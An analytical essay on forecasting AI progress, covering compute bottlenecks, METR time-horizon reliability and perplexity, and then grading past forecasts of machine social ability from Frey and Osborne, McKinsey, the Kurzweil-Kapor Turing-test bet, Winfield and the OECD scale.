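Computing power could hold research back even if AI did all the thinking, because new ideas need experiments and experiments need chips. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, in the sense that it is proportional to

√(labour × computing power).

Making researchers 1.6 times as productive would then make progress only √1.6, or about 1.26, times as fast. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one expert estimated the true productivity gain at 1.6 times when Anthropic's staff were claiming 4 times. By October, staff claimed 12 times in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People tend to overstate such gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

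By the same formula, researchers would have to be 2.9 times as productive for progress to reach 1.7 times the old rate. METR found no strong signs that shortages of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information.

Reliability is another reason to expect delay. If b is 1 in METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of

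12 hours / 99 ≈ 7 minutes.

It would need 6.6 more doublings to do 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, which would take more than two years at four months per doubling. Nobody has measured horizons at 99% well, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a system that replaces a professional has to be dependable on long jobs, and a date calculated from the 50% horizon leaves out the time needed to become that dependable.

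The last argument is that current methods may not be enough. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR's update of 20 November included tasks whose answers a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

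If good judgement requires a new training method, or if working with someone for months requires a model that keeps learning after its training ends, then the date of human-level AI depends on an invention whose timing existing trends cannot predict. Forecasters can reply that automated researchers would find the invention sooner, but choosing a promising line of research also takes judgement, so these researchers' poor judgement might slow the search.

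In late November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its models' perplexity, and proposed that companies use this measure to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and is based on the same loss that training reduces. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the figures as showing little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge leap by GPT-6.2. That suggests progress in this first stage of training has sped up outside Anthropic too. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. Perplexity is also an average over the whole sample, so a model could lower it by getting better at predicting computer code without getting better at predicting what an insulted brother will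 say next.

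## What was forecast about social ability and how it turned out

A forecast that AI will match people at "most tasks" doesn't show how well the forecaster expects it to deal with people. A few forecasters have named social or emotional ability directly, which makes their forecasts easier to grade. Some of them expected machines to take longer than they did to reason well about people in writing. Other forecasts depend on tests that nobody has run.

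### Social intelligence as a barrier to automation

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They thought jobs requiring social intelligence were mostly safe.

They described 702 occupations using O*NET, a US government database that rates what each job demands of the people who do it. Of the nine ratings they chose, four concerned social intelligence:

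- social perceptiveness, or noticing how others react and understanding why;
- negotiation, or bringing people together to settle their differences;
- persuasion, or getting others to change their minds or behaviour;
- assisting and caring for others, including medical care and emotional support.

The other five covered creativity, dexterity and work in cramped spaces.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model then estimated a probability for all 702, on the principle that jobs with similar ratings should have similar probabilities. It measured similarity as

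e^(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between two jobs' ratings and ℓ is a length fitted to the data. If d equals ℓ, the similarity is 0.61. If d is three times ℓ, it is only 0.01, so a labelled job affects little beyond its near neighbours. Recreational therapists came out at 0.3% and telemarketers at 99%, so a job that consists largely of persuasion was not safe on that account.

This method could not test whether social intelligence is a barrier to automation. The researchers had already made that judgement when they labelled the 70 jobs, and the model extended it to the rest. The model reproduced their labels well, which shows only that they labelled consistently.

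Ten years later, Frey and Osborne withdrew part of the claim in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought that, as a general rule, AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely, including social ones. They had noted in 2013 that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need only a large collection of human jokes and a way to score its own attempts, and language models now had both. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers.

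Frey and Osborne still saw social ability as a barrier to automation for in-person meetings and long-standing relationships. Amazon, for instance, gives big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager but uses AI for smaller contracts. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and they think trust built through personal relationships probably helps. When venture capital went remote during the pandemic, investors turned to partners they had worked with before.

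The barrier they described in 2013 concerned what computers could do. The newer examples instead mostly concern whom people prefer to deal with and what a company risks if its chatbot makes something up. A machine could become an excellent judge of people without changing whom they prefer to deal with.

The 2013 forecast applied only "in the absence of major leaps". Language models are arguably such a leap, and if so, the forecast stopped applying rather than being proved wrong. Even then, it would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a career in remote sales.

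Later results count against two of the reappraisal's own claims. Frey and Osborne suggested, when GPT-4 was the leading model, that language models might already be near their upper limit. Newer models have since almost closed the gap between GPT-4 and people on ToMBench. Frey and Osborne also argued that language models compete with average people rather than top performers, because the models learn from text written mostly by average people, but AI systems have since out-persuaded debate champions.

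### Dates that moved by decades

The consultancy McKinsey tried to date social ability more precisely. For a 2017 report on automation, it broke about 800 occupations down into some 2,000 activities and rated how much of each of 18 human capabilities every activity needed. Three of the 18 were social and emotional:

- sensing, or identifying what state someone is in;
- reasoning, or drawing conclusions from that state and choosing a response;
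- output, or producing a suitable response in words or body language.

McKinsey then estimated when technology would match the median person, and the top quarter of people, on each capability. The dates were based largely on expert judgement, with no agreed test that a machine had to pass.

McKinsey revised its 2017 forecasts in *The economic potential of generative AI* in 2023. The earliest date for matching the median person at understanding language, for example, moved from 2027 to 2023. Deseret News reported that McKinsey now expected machines to match the top quarter of people in creativity, language, and social and emotional reasoning and sensing 20 to 25 years earlier than it had in 2017. If the new dates are 2023 or later, the 2017 forecasts must have put them in 2043 or later.

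The two sets of estimates were made six years apart, so the expected date moved earlier by more than three years for every year that passed. Experts who revise their estimates by that much probably had little evidence for the earlier ones. The new dates come from the same kind of judgement, so they may be no more reliable.

The top quarter starts at the 75th percentile, which is above the median adult but well short of outperforming nearly every adult. Machines have reached that level on written tests of social and emotional reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at about the 94th percentile of pilot applicants on the teamwork test, and the models that took the test of blended emotions averaged at about the 84th. Both results date from 2024 or early 2025, about two decades before McKinsey's original forecast date. However, McKinsey's forecast was about the tasks people do at work, and choosing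 among prepared answers is only a small part of those.

GPT-5.2 was still far behind people at one sensing task, telling where someone is looking. McKinsey's experts brought forward their forecast for sensing by about as much as their forecast for reasoning, although the advance that prompted the revision was in language. They may have taken fluent text as a sign of progress in reading faces and voices, where there had been much less.

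### Two arguments about 2029

The best-specified forecast, and one of the oldest, is a 2002 bet between Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet.

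The rules are in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, three of them human and one a machine, for two hours per candidate. Each judge then says which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass a trial, the machine has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
2. Its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

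A full session has at least three such trials, according to the rules quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

The first condition is easier than it looks. If each judge independently takes a candidate for human with probability p, the chance of winning over at least two of three is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

In the five-minute tests of 2024, judges thought real people were human 67% of the time and GPT-4 was human 54% of the time. At those rates, a real person would meet the condition about 75% of the time and GPT-4 about 56%. Judges should be better at telling them apart in a two-hour test, because they can return to an earlier answer or watch for changes of character.

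Even a perfect imitator could fail the second condition. If the judges could not distinguish the machine from the three people, its rank among the four would be random, and it would finish in the top two about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. A machine that seems more human than people do, as GPT-4.5 did in five-minute conversations, would have a better chance.

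Kapor's argument was largely about emotion and experience. People have bodies, their feelings shape what they can think, and much of what they know comes from experience and is never written down. He could imagine a machine winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which rewards the recall of facts, but not impersonating a person under skilled questioning. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Kurzweil countered that research to reverse-engineer the human brain was accelerating, and that researchers would learn from it how to write programs that think like people.

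Neither man's reasoning has held up very well. Language models learned by predicting vast amounts of text and owe little to brain scans, so Kurzweil may win for a reason he didn't give. Kapor was right that much experience goes unrecorded, but he underestimated how much people do record. For example, a judge might ask what it's like to sit with a dying parent, which thousands of people have described at length.

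The bet still appears to be open, since nobody seems to have held a session under its rules. For years, people have commonly claimed that a program passed some version of the test. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a boy from Odessa with poor English, convinced a third of its judges that it was human. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

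Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 60%. The market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. The 60% therefore also depends on whether somebody organises the test in time, and doubts about that would lower it even among traders who were sure a machine could pass.

In February 2014, after Kurzweil repeated his prediction in a newspaper interview, the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield disputed it in an essay called *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*. He argued that a machine that was good only at logic would not be as smart as a human, because human intelligence consists of other abilities too, including emotional intelligence, which people need for making decisions, and social intelligence, which he described as intuiting what others believe and empathising with them.

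Winfield also argued that intelligence depends on having a body, and that engineers didn't know how to design a body and a mind together. Adults get their intelligence from years of growth and upbringing, which nobody knew how to reproduce in a robot. In Winfield's view, more computing power alone would not solve these problems.

His first point has held up best, since most definitions of human-level AI now require a range of abilities. The others look somewhat weaker now. Language models with no body or childhood match people on written tests of what others believe, partly because of more computing power. Still, Winfield was writing about robots, and when Claude models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood its surroundings. He gave no test that would settle the matter, and he fairly complained that those who predicted human-level robots hadn't defined the term either.

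### A scale with a date on it

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has produced a scale of social ability that describes each level, which forecasters had lacked. The OECD uses it to rate existing systems, not to make predictions, but anyone can state a prediction in terms of its levels.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed behaviour and scripted replies | detect that somebody is there |
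| 2 | recall events, adapt slightly, detect emotion from tone and context | recognise individuals |
| 3 | interpret body language, infer intentions, keep a consistent personality | take turns at a road junction |
| 4 | handle ambiguity, understand motives and roles in a group | attract a waiter's attention |
| 5 | fit into any social setting, with unlimited memory and deep emotional understanding | learn new social norms |

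Each level combines seven dimensions. Three describe the setting (embodiment, social memory and identity), and four are skills (communication, handling emotions, social perception and social problem solving).

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. The experts credited GPT-4o with strong social memory but marked it down for having no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. AIBO has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving social problems. A single level doesn't show this difference, and because it also depends on embodiment and perception, a chatbot might never raise its level by giving better advice in text.

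The order of the levels also fits language models poorly. The scale puts interpreting body language at level 3 and describing a scene from another person's perspective at level 5, but language models have done better at the level 5 task, at least in written stories. They correctly answer most questions about who knows what, while the best model in one test of body language scored about half as well as human experts.

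The OECD also states that AI "lacks theory of mind". That was too strong even at the time, because GPT-4 had already matched people on several standard tests. It would be more defensible to say that models often fail to use what they have inferred about people. The chapter also describes ChatGPT's social memory as strong, then lists limited social memory among AI's remaining problems.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that the evidence behind the rating is thin. Social interaction lacks formal tests, so the rating relies on expert judgement. The evidence is also old. The OECD released the indicators in June 2025, but the ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, and its *From PISA to AI* leaves reasoning models such as o3 to the next edition. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections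 and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year, but no revised social rating seems to have appeared.

New forecasts about work already use the scale. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the ratings with what each occupation requires, to indicate which jobs AI may affect over the next five to ten years. It finds that AI is furthest from meeting the requirements of jobs that need interpersonal understanding, judgement and responsibility. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that community and social service jobs have the largest gap, at 6.4 on the index, followed by legal and teaching jobs at 5.8.

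This resembles what Frey and Osborne concluded in 2013, and it has a similar weakness. The result depends on experts first judging how well machines handle people. If that judgement has not been updated since November 2024, the gap for a social worker may be smaller than the index suggests, at least for the parts of the job done by phone or in writing.

### Overtaken or untested

The remaining tests would take very different amounts of time. Three trials under the Kurzweil-Kapor rules would take 72 hours of typed interviews, which a university department could arrange in two weeks. Testing whether clients would trust a machine with a relationship lasting years would itself take years. Winfield's forecast can't be checked until somebody writes a test for it.

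| Forecast | Criterion | Date | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: social intelligence protects jobs | whether computers can do the work | about 2023 to 2033 | overtaken for much remote persuasion and negotiation |
| Frey and Osborne's reappraisal: language models are near their limit and compete with average people | none stated | none | overtaken on written tests and in persuasion |
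| McKinsey, 2017: top-quarter social and emotional reasoning | expert judgement of performance at work | 2043 or later | overtaken on written tests; untested across whole jobs |
| McKinsey, 2023: top-quarter social and emotional sensing | expert judgement of performance at work | 20 to 25 years before its 2017 date | untested at work; models trail people at reading gaze and body language |
| Frey and Osborne's reappraisal: long-standing relationships stay human | whether firms and clients hand them over | none, "without major leaps" | untested over years |
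| Kapor: no machine passes; Kurzweil: one does | two-hour interviews, three judges, votes and ranks | 2029 | untested; nobody seems to have held a session |
| Winfield: robots won't be as smart as humans | none stated | 2029 | untested; his argument from the need for a body is weaker than it was |
| OECD: social interaction at level 2 of 5 (a rating, not a forecast) | expert judgement on seven dimensions | November 2024 | out of date; no revised rating seems to have appeared |
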